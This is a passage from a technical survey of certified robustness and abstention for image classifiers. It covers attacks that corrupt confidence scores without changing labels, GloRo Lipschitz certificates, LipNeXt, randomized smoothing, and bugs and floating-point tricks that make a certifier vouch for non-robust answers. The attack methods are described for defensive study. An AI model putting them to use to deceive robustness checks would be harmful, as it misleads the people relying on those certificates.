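A certificate can be combined with a statistical bound on error. Under the certify-or-abstain rule, an attacked input can receive a wrong answer only if the base classifier mislabels the clean input. A binomial bound on that classifier's error rate, measured on all clean inputs, therefore also bounds the share of attacked inputs that receive a wrong answer. The student network of Melis and colleagues mislabelled 20.79% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If those images are a fair sample that nobody used to tune the network, then with 99.9% confidence its true error rate is at most about 22%, and so is the expected share of wrong answers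 under any attack within 2/255. The clean inputs must still come from the sampled distribution, even though the attacked versions may not follow it. The selective risk has no such limit, because the attacker can force abstentions on correctly labelled images, which reduces the number of answers without reducing the number of mistakes.

### Attacks on the selector

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) attacks a model's confidence score without changing any of its predicted labels. The attack shifts each pixel of an image slightly, lowering the confidence if the predicted label is correct and raising it if the label is wrong. If the shift would change the label, the attack halves it and tries again. Overall accuracy stays exactly the same, so someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

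The first test of the attack used EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet classifier with 77.67% accuracy. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each colour value by at most 0.005, slightly more than one step of 1/255. After the attack, almost all of the model's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The selective risk, averaged over all coverage levels, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. This average would be about 56% if every mistake ranked above every correct prediction, so the attack produced close to the worst possible ranking.

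The trained selector did no better. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a SelectiveNet model on CIFAR-10 with the same maximum change and compared error rates at a fixed coverage of 77.8%. Attacking the softmax score raised the error rate among the answers from 0.67% to 8.29%, while attacking the selection head directly raised it to 7.72%. The model mislabels 646 of the 10,000 test images, of which it answered about 52 before the softmax attack and about 645 after it.

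The attack as described requires the true labels, which are hard to get at scale, though a second accurate model's predictions could replace them. Some attackers don't need labels. For example, someone who wants a lender to make bad loans can raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "reject". The attack can also work without access to the target's parameters. When Galil and El-Yaniv computed the changes on ten other networks and allowed a maximum change of 0.05, EfficientNetB0's average selective risk still rose to 30.1%.

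A robustness certificate would not stop this kind of attack, because it protects the label and not the decision to answer. Some certifiers do bound the confidence itself, but mainly for inputs unlike the training data. As long as the labels stay fixed, the number of wrong answers under a threshold or a certificate can't exceed the number of clean images that the base classifier gets wrong. A certificate enforces this condition, while a confidence threshold leaves the attacker free to change the label as well.

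Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested selection when the attack does change labels. They compared their own form of adversarial training with six established ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For each comparison, they fixed the network architecture, training budget, attack and data augmentation (random alterations that enlarge the training set), and they trained every model three times. They then measured accuracy and selection on clean images, images attacked with AutoAttack, and images with ordinary corruptions.

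Their main measure of selection is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). To compute it, one ranks the test images by confidence and has the model answer them in that order, most confident first. The AUGRC is the share of all test images answered wrongly, averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better. If a model mislabels 40% of the images, a random ranking gives an AUGRC of about 20%, and a perfect ranking, with all the mistakes at the end, gives 8%. The measure therefore depends on both the number of mistakes and how well the confidence score separates them from correct answers.

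Higher accuracy under attack did not reliably lower AUGRC. In one CIFAR-10 setting, standard adversarial training reached 52.07% accuracy under attack, and a 2024 refinement called IKL-AT reached 55.85%, but their AUGRCs were almost the same, at 12.20% and 12.14%. A perfect confidence ranking would have given 11.49% for the first model and 9.75% for the second, so IKL-AT made fewer mistakes but was worse at giving them low confidence. But in the setting with basic augmentation, the two most accurate of the six established methods also had the lowest AUGRC under attack.

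Sournac and colleagues also measured how many attacked images a model could answer with an error rate of at most 5%. Three strong established methods could answer 26%, 23% and 18% of them. Those figures assume a threshold chosen using the attacked images, and a threshold set on clean images would probably let through more mistakes. AutoAttack also tries only to change the label, so an attacker who knows about the threshold could do more damage by making the model confident in the wrong label. Their own method trains the network to keep its confidence stable under attack, and it had the lowest AUGRC in every setting they report for CIFAR-10. It improves results against the attacks they ran but provides no proof for any input.

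### Training the model to abstain under attack

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, designed abstention specifically for attacked inputs by adding an "abstain" class to the network. During training, an attack searches near each image for a version that the network mislabels without abstaining, and the network learns to label such versions correctly or abstain on them. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much this counts relative to labelling clean images correctly.

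Laidlaw and Feizi compared this with a simpler rule that closely resembles certify-or-abstain, in which the model answers only if the input is more than a margin $\gamma$ from the decision boundary. They prove that if this distance could be measured exactly, setting $\gamma$ to the attacker's budget would keep the rate of wrong answers under attack at or below the base classifier's error rate on clean images. In practice they replaced the measurement with an attack, and the model abstains only if the attack finds a different label within $\gamma$. The rule they tested is therefore certify-or-abstain with an unsound certifier.

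Some of their CIFAR-10 results, for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, were:

| Model | Clean images answered correctly | Clean images withheld | Clean images answered wrongly | Images on which an attack obtained a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no abstention | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Margin rule, $\gamma$ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Trained abstention, $\lambda$ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
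| Trained abstention, $\lambda$ = 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

For trained abstention, the last column counts an image if any of six attacks succeeded, but Laidlaw and Feizi ran only one attack against the other two models. This makes trained abstention look somewhat worse than it would in an equal test. A single attack can also miss many errors. For the model with $\lambda$ = 1, each of the six attacks alone obtained wrong answers on between 13.5% and 30.1% of the images, but together they reached 35.8%. A seventh attack might find more, and Tramèr has raised similar doubts about many published detectors.

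Even so, these figures compare well with what certification can guarantee. At the same budget, the student network of Melis and colleagues mislabels 46.31% of clean images, so under the certify-or-abstain rule the proof guarantees only that wrong answers won't exceed that share. An attacker would probably achieve a smaller share, since the certifier would also have to accept each mislabelled image. The models with abstention in the table did much better against the attacks that Laidlaw and Feizi tried, and they answered more clean images correctly than the 35.84% that the student could certify. A developer who expects only known attacks could reasonably prefer them. The certificate's limit is weaker, but it holds against every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented.

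### The approaches compared

| Approach | What it promises | For which inputs | Under what assumption | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | With the guaranteed-risk procedure, an error rate among answers of at most $b$, with probability at least $1-\delta$; otherwise nothing | New inputs from the calibration distribution, on average | Calibration inputs are independent draws from the distribution the model will face | A labelled calibration sample and some withheld correct answers |
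| Trained selector | Coverage near the target; the same bound on errors if one adds the guaranteed-risk procedure | New inputs from the calibration distribution, on average | The same as for a threshold | Usually a separate training run for each target coverage, plus calibration |
| Abstention trained against attacks | Nothing proved; measured error rates under the attacks tried | Test images and their attacked versions | Future attacks are no stronger than those tried | Slower training and more abstentions on clean images |
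| Robustness certificate with certify-or-abstain | Every answer is the label that the base classifier gives to the clean input, whether or not that label is correct | Each answered input, whatever its distribution | The change is within the certified radius and the certifier is sound | A certifier run for every input, usually lower clean accuracy, and abstentions wherever the proof fails |

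## Deterministic certificates from bounds on how fast outputs can change

The certify-or-abstain rule needs a certifier that can keep up with the inputs a system receives, and complete certifiers are often too slow. A much faster approach uses a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. The developer computes this limit once, after training. Each certificate then takes only a few additions and comparisons on top of the ordinary run that produces the label. The certificate is also deterministic, so it has no permitted failure probability, unlike one based on statistical bounds.

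### An extra score for abstaining

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a classifier's label cannot have this property unless the label is always the same, because it jumps at the decision boundary. The scores behind the label can have it. Leino and colleagues use this in their GloRo Nets (short for globally robust networks), which put a separate bound $K_i$ on each class score $f_i$:

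$$|f_i(x) - f_i(x')| \le K_i \, \|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

If $K_i$ is 4, for example, moving the input by 0.1 changes score $i$ by at most 0.4.

Let $j$ be the class with the highest score at the received input $x$. When the input moves by at most $r$, a rival class $i$ can gain at most $K_i r$ and class $j$ can lose at most $K_j r$. Leino and colleagues add both amounts to the rival's score and use the highest result as the score for abstaining:

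$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j} \big( f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\, r \big).$$

The model outputs the option with the highest score, where the options are the classes and ⊥. Only class $j$ can score higher than ⊥, because the ⊥ score is at least as high as that of every other class.

To see that a label which beats ⊥ is locally robust, suppose that $f_j(x) > f_\bot(x)$ and take any $x'$ within $r$ of $x$. For every rival $i$,

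$$f_i(x') \;\le\; f_i(x) + K_i r \;\le\; f_\bot(x) - K_j r \;<\; f_j(x) - K_j r \;\le\; f_j(x').$$

The first and last steps use the Lipschitz bounds, the second uses the definition of the ⊥ score, and the third uses the assumption that $j$ beats ⊥. Class $j$ therefore still has the highest score at $x'$. The proof uses only the network's scores at $x$ and the bounds, not its behaviour at $x'$.

Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and every $K_i$ is 4. The second-highest score is 3, so the ⊥ score is $3 + 8r$. At a radius of 0.2, the ⊥ score is 4.6 and the model returns the first label. At a radius of 0.3, it is 5.4 and the model abstains. This method can certify the answer at any radius below 0.25, where the ⊥ score reaches 5.

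Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the bounds by ten. The scores become 50, 30 and 10, and every $K_i$ becomes 40. The softmax confidence in the first label rises from about 87% to nearly 100%, so a model that abstains below 90% confidence would abstain before the change and answer after it. The certificate doesn't change. The ⊥ score is now 46 at radius 0.2 and 54 at radius 0.3, so the model still gives the same label at 0.2 and abstains at 0.3.

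The ⊥ score assumes the worst about both classes at once, although there may be no single change to the input that lowers one score and raises the other as fast as possible. Leino and colleagues therefore also give a tighter version, which bounds the lead $f_j - f_i$ directly with one constant $K_{ij}$ in place of the sum $K_i + K_j$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, if the whole list of scores moves by at most $L$ times the distance that the input moves, a lead can change by at most $\sqrt{2}L$ times that distance. Brau and colleagues state the resulting certificate as a radius:

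$$\frac{f_j(x) - \max_{i \ne j} f_i(x)}{\sqrt{2}\, L}.$$

With a lead of 2 and $L = 4$, this radius is about 0.35, so the model could give the answer that it withheld at 0.3. Here, $L = 4$ is a stronger condition than a constant of 4 for each score separately.

### Bounding a network layer by layer

A network applies its layers one after another, so their limits multiply. If one layer can at most double a distance and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the limit is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. The common ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases a distance, so its limit is 1. For a plain network of $n$ matrices with ReLU between them, this gives a bound on the lead of class $j$ over class $i$:

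$$K_{ij} = \|w_j - w_i\| \prod_{l=1}^{n-1} \|M_l\|.$$

Here $M_l$ is the matrix of layer $l$, and $w_i$ is the row of the last matrix that produces score $i$.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is always a valid bound, but it can be far too large. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate of its input and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the tightest bound is 1. A certifier that used the product would certify only a quarter of the radius that the tightest bound allows.

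For networks with standard training, the product is too large to be useful. Leino and colleagues computed a bound on the order of ten million for a CIFAR-10 network, so a lead of 10 certifies a radius of about one millionth. The developer therefore has to train the network to keep the bound small.

### Training with an answer that is never correct

GloRo training adds ⊥ to the list of classes and never makes it the right answer. It can otherwise use the ordinary classification loss, which rewards a high softmax probability for the correct label. In the example with scores 5, 3 and 1, suppose that the first label is correct and the radius is 0.2. Including the ⊥ score of 4.6 lowers the probability of the correct label from 87% to 55%. The model would already serve this answer, but training can still reduce the loss by widening the lead or lowering the bounds. Multiplying all the scores and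 bounds by ten does not help an image that fails the certificate. At radius 0.3, where this example fails, it would reduce the probability of the correct label from 38% to 2%.

Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss with two parts, balanced by a weight. One part rewards accuracy without ⊥, and the other penalises how much adding ⊥ changes the model's probabilities. They also replaced ReLU with MinMax, an activation that sorts numbers in pairs and whose output, like ReLU's, can change no faster than its input. This raised VRA substantially.

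Their method uses a global bound, which holds for every pair of inputs. A local bound covers only the ball around one input, so it can be smaller, but the certifier has to compute it again for each input. Leino and colleagues prove that using a global bound need not mean certifying fewer images. If a local bound can certify some finite set of points at radius $r$, another classifier exists that gives those points the same labels and can certify all of them with a global bound.

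The proof constructs that classifier by drawing a boundary midway between points with different labels. By the halfway argument, such points are more than $2r$ apart if they are locally robust at radius $r$. The score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Every point in the set then has a score with absolute value greater than $r$, and the score never changes faster than the input does. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this classifier.

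In practice, training partly achieved this. The CIFAR-10 GloRo Net had a global bound of 15.8. Leino and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs between which the scores changed fastest, and showed that the true limit was at least 11.0. Using 11.0 as the bound would raise VRA from 58% to about 64%, which is therefore the most that a tighter global bound could achieve for this network. Similar searches around individual test images found an average rate of only 3.7, so local bounds might certify more images, but they would require extra computation for each one.

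The method's main advantage in 2021 was speed. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for a method based on local Lipschitz bounds and about 42 minutes for a later version of Wong and Kolter's method.

### Results in 2021 and in 2026

Leino and colleagues reported these $\ell_2$ results. The attack was PGD. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

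| Data | Radius | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The best earlier deterministic methods had reached VRAs of 47.9%, 51.3% and 20.1%. Under the certify-or-abstain rule, the CIFAR-10 network would withhold correct answers on 18.6% of clean images. The radius is so small that an attacker who spreads the allowed change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each color value by only about two-thirds of an intensity level.

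Much of the later progress came from better layers. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input and preserves every length, so multiplying the limits of a stack of such matrices gives the stack's exact limit, 1. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used orthogonal layers in a CIFAR-10 network with 81.6% clean accuracy and 70.6% VRA at 36/255.

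The strongest deterministic $\ell_2$ results so far appear to be in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Most earlier methods rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every training step, which is slow. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the matrix by a small rotation at each step. They approximate the rotation with the first few terms of a series and remove the accumulated error after each pass through the training data.

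LipNeXt also avoids convolutions, the sliding filters used in most image networks. The paper proves that, when an image wraps round at its edges, a filter on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes information from neighbouring positions by shifting parts of the signal. These simpler operations made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

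| Data | Radius | Clean accuracy | VRA | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 512 million |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 512 million |
| CIFAR-100, with synthetic training images | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 512 million |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 256 million |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 2 billion |
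| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 2 billion |

At the 2021 radius, VRA has risen by more than 23 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 12 on Tiny-ImageNet. The share of clean CIFAR-10 images on which the rule withholds a correct answer has fallen from 18.6% to 11.0%. Some of the gain comes from the synthetic images. Without them, a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters reached 73.2% on CIFAR-10. At the two larger radii, it did slightly worse than a model a quarter of its size, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

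The LipNeXt paper claims an improvement of 3 percentage points in certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 36/255, but the comparison is with an earlier network trained without synthetic images. With synthetic images, that design reached 40.7% using 86 million parameters, only half a point below LipNeXt's 41.2%. The improvement at radius 1 is clearer, from 14.2% to 22.4%.

These certificates are much less useful against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Covering $\ell_\infty$ changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an $\ell_2$ radius slightly above 108/255, so LipNeXt can guarantee a certified accuracy of at most 55.8% against such changes, whereas the student network of Melis and colleagues reached 65.08% with a certifier designed for $\ell_\infty$. At 8/255, an $\ell_\infty$ attack reduced the accuracy of Lai and colleagues' network to 21.0%, while several networks trained to resist such attacks have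 a certified accuracy of about 35%. Leino and colleagues had already noted that the layer-by-layer product is loose when computed for $\ell_\infty$.

### Certifying a set of labels

Some abstentions occur because the image fits more than one label. EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs in ten land-use classes, gives each photograph one correct label even if it shows a highway crossing a river. A classifier may reasonably give both classes high scores, and a small change to the image can then change which class scores higher. In one experiment, a standard GloRo Net abstained on 39% of the highway photographs. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) propose certifying a small set of labels in such cases.

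The starting point is the top-$k$ set, the $k$ labels with the highest scores. One could require this set to stay the same everywhere within distance $r$ of the input, even if the order of its labels changes. But for a fixed $k$ above 1, this condition isn't weaker than ordinary local robustness. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 2.9, and each lead can change by at most 8 per unit of distance. Within a radius of 0.2, any lead can then shrink by up to 1.6. The first label leads the second by 2, so the model can certify it alone. The model can't certify the top two labels as a set, because the second label leads the third by only 0.1.

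Relaxed top-$K$ robustness therefore requires a stable top-$k$ set for at least one $k$ from 1 to $K$. For each $k$, the certifier takes the smallest lead of any label inside the set over any label outside it and subtracts the most that the lead can shrink:

$$m_k(x) = \min_{j \text{ inside},\; i \text{ outside}} \big( f_j(x) - f_i(x) - K_{ij}\, r \big).$$

If $m_k(x)$ is above zero for some $k$ up to $K$, the model can return the top $k$ labels as a set, and otherwise it abstains. Suppose the scores are 5, 4.8 and 1, and a radius of 0.3 allows leads to shrink by up to 2.4. The first label leads the second by only 0.2, so no single label can be certified. Both lead the third by at least 3.8, so the model can return the two as a set.

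The guarantee for an attacked input also becomes weaker. If the received input is within $r$ of the clean one, both have the same top-$k$ set for the certified $k$. The base classifier's label for the clean input must then be in the served set, but the attacker may be able to change which label in the set comes first. The attacker may also influence the set's size, since the received input can pass at a different $k$ from the clean one.

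When some groupings are acceptable and others aren't, the developer can list the permitted groups in advance. Leino and Fredrikson call this affinity robustness. A stable set then counts only if all its labels belong to one permitted group. For CIFAR-100, they used the 20 "superclasses" that come with the data, each containing five related classes. For EuroSAT, one version lets any class share a set with highway and river, and lets the two kinds of cropland appear together. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.141, they found:

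| Data | What the certificate covers | VRA | Images withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | One label | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Permitted groups | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| EuroSAT | Any set of up to three labels | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | One label | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | One superclass | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Any set of up to five labels | 36.0% | 56.2% |

The VRA figures aren't directly comparable. Part of the increase comes from an easier test, because in the relaxed versions an answer counts as correct if the right label is anywhere in the largest certified set. The looser objective may also help training. On CIFAR-100, the network trained for sets of up to five labels certified a single label for 5% of the images on which the standard network abstained. Whether a set is useful depends on the application. A map-maker may accept "highway or river", but a system that must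 choose one action may gain nothing from a set whose labels call for different actions.

### Faults in the certifier's code

The proof for the ⊥ score assumes valid bounds and a correct comparison, but an implementation can have errors in either. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make the public GloRo code certify answers that were not robust.

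For the first, they trained an MNIST network without robust training to an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved all the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. The two changes offset each other, so the network's true sensitivity stayed essentially the same. But the code reported a VRA of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, compared with 62.8% for a network trained for robustness. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images that the code had certified.

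The error was in the code that estimates spectral norms. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, and after each round it divides the vector by its length to bring the length back to 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added $10^{-9}$ to the length, which hardly matters for weights of ordinary size. But if a layer consists of a single weight of $10^{-5}$, the length after one round is only $10^{-10}$. The rescaled vector then has a length of 1/11 instead of 1 and keeps shrinking, so the code underestimates the layer's spectral norm. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a model that appears far more robust than it is. Even if the attacker chooses only the initial weights and the user then does the robust training, the code can still certify answers that aren't robust.

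The second fault was in the comparison with ⊥. The code excluded every class whose score equalled the highest score from the search for the strongest rival, when it should have excluded only the predicted class. If all the scores are equal, no rival remains, the ⊥ score becomes minus infinity, and the code certifies the answer at any radius, even though the input is on the decision boundary and has no robustness. With scores of 3, 3 and 3, bounds of 4 and a radius of 0.2, the correct ⊥ score is 4.6, and the model should abstain. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can search for an input that makes every score zero, without tampering with the model. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

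The third fault comes from floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic computers normally use. In a network with weights of about $10^{-38}$, the code rounded its Lipschitz bounds to zero. A bound of zero means the scores never change, so the code certified every output at every radius.

### Why the usual estimate is not a bound

Even without these errors, power iteration, the method the code uses to compute spectral norms, doesn't give an upper bound. It measures the factor by which the matrix lengthens one particular vector. The spectral norm is the largest such factor for any vector, so the estimate is never too high and is usually slightly too low. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. Power iteration from (1, 1) gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997, but from (0, 1) it gives 1 at every step. An estimate that is 2% too low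 makes the certified radius about 2% too large.

Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above, so it can stop after any round and still give a valid bound. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then multiplies the transpose of the matrix by the matrix, which squares the spectral norm, and takes the square root of the new Frobenius norm. Each further round squares the spectral norm again and so requires one more square root. For the same example, the successive bounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

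### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues built their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a written specification. The specification for the final check covers every network and input that could have produced the given scores. If the supplied numbers are valid bounds on the leads and the program certifies the answer, no input within the radius gets a different label. They also verified the code that computes the bounds. The program works with exact fractions, so it makes no untracked rounding errors. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

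| Data | $\ell_2$ radius | Clean accuracy | VRA | VRA below the unverified code's | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 0.22 points | 19 hours |

After this one-off computation, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. Verification lowers VRA very little on a given network. VRA drops far more because the certifier accepts only dense networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, with ReLU activations and no bias terms (the constants that layers usually add to their outputs). When Tobler and colleagues wrote, the best unverified VRA for CIFAR-10 at the same radius was already 78.1%, from a more advanced network.

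### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof leaves another gap because it describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds at almost every step. Rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so the network as it runs is not Lipschitz. Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate the network's sensitivity, which leaves a safety margin that might be large enough to cover the rounding errors.

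Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding invalidates certificates for the three networks from the Dafny study. He found pairs of inputs that refute certificates from the verified program, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. At the standard radii, he searched the storable images around each certified test image and found no counterexample. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor problem in practice for normally trained 32-bit networks, though the certifier does not guarantee this.

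In a 16-bit format, the radii rose to between $4 \times 10^{-4}$ and $9 \times 10^{-3}$. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is less precise than the one Murray tested. Rounding would be a greater concern for a developer who also ran such a network in bfloat16.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the final layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the outputs almost unchanged and does not affect the Lipschitz bounds. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding one million to 0.37, rounding, and subtracting one million gives 0.375.

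The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the radius that got a different label. With similar changes, Murray refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued for CIFAR-10). A better search might find more counterexamples.

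Murray's own certifier keeps the Lipschitz bound for exact arithmetic and separately bounds the rounding error at every input within the radius. It certifies an answer only if the lead is large enough to cover both. It rejects every answer for which he had found a counterexample and still takes only milliseconds per input. It loses little VRA except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network more precisely before deployment recovers most of the loss.

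He proved the underlying theory in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program without a machine-checked proof. Users can therefore choose between verified code that ignores rounding in the network and unverified code that accounts for it. Both programs handle only dense ReLU networks, so neither can check a model such as LipNeXt.

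## Certificates from random noise that hold with high probability

Lipschitz certificates require a network whose layers have small, computable bounds, which rules out most existing large models. Randomized smoothing uses only the labels that a model outputs. It has the model classify many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. The larger that label's share, the larger the certified radius. But the certificate can be wrong with a small probability that the user chooses, and each answer may take thousands of runs of the network.

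### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $F$ and define a smoothed classifier $\bar F$, which returns the label that $F$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

$$\bar F(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(F(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

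The noise $\varepsilon$ shifts every number in the image independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $\bar F$ gives the same label to every point at an $\ell_2$ distance of less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, the simpler radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is always valid.

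The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, while a vote share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64.

The guarantee applies to $\bar F$, not to the original network $F$, and the two can disagree. Suppose $F$ labels numbers between −0.6 and 0.6 "negative" and all others "positive", and let $\sigma = 1$. At 0, $F$ outputs "negative", but about 55% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so $\bar F$ outputs "positive". A system that relies on the certificate must therefore return the label from $\bar F$. The earlier results on the certify-or-abstain rule then apply with $\bar F$ in place of $F$, apart from the small probability of error.

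### Where the radius comes from

The proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. It assumes only that $F$ gives label $A$ to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. If an attacker moves the input by $\delta$, the noisy copies move with it. The worst possible $F$ would give label $A$ to exactly the points that the move makes relatively less likely.

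For Gaussian noise, the change in likelihood depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $F$ therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from $x$. Moving the input towards this boundary reduces the distance by $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations, so label $A$ keeps at least this share of the votes:

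$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, moving the input by 0.3 leaves the top class with at least 75% of the votes. The certified radius is 0.64, the distance at which this guaranteed share falls to one half.

Because this worst classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone. For a particular classifier, though, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. In the number-line example, noise lands between −0.6 and 0.6 at most about 45% of the time from any starting point, so $\bar F$ outputs "positive" everywhere, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.12 at 0.

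In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues prove the same result from a Lipschitz property. For any network, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Smoothing therefore provides the kind of bound that GloRo Nets have to obtain by training. However, the certifier can't compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it from a sample of votes.

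### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Cohen and colleagues give two procedures. PREDICT returns a label without a radius:

1. Classify $n$ noisy copies of the input and count the votes for each label.
2. Take the two labels with the most votes.
3. Compute how likely a fair coin would be to split their combined votes at least this unevenly. If this probability is at most $\alpha$, return the leading label; otherwise abstain.

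If 100 votes are split between two labels and $\alpha$ is 0.001, PREDICT answers only when one label gets at least 67 votes. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than $\bar F(x)$ is at most $\alpha$.

CERTIFY also returns a radius:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the winner as a guess at the most likely label.
2. Classify a fresh batch, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that label.
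3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on its true share that holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. This is the same kind of binomial bound as in the guaranteed-risk procedure, applied to votes.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the class that won the first may have received some of its votes by chance. If that class is the wrong guess, its true share is at most one half, so CERTIFY will almost always abstain.

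CERTIFY can return a label with any certified radius above zero. To apply the certify-or-abstain rule, the developer adds a check that serves the label only if the returned radius exceeds the required $r$. An answer from PREDICT can't pass this check. PREDICT's label is probably the one that $\bar F$ gives to the received input, but that input may be very close to a decision boundary.

### Too few votes or too small a radius

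The model may abstain because it has too few votes to establish a majority, or because the majority is clear but the certified radius is smaller than required. The table shows both cases for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Noisy copies | Votes for the leading label | Lower bound on its share | Certified radius | Output if $r$ = 0.5 | Output if $r$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
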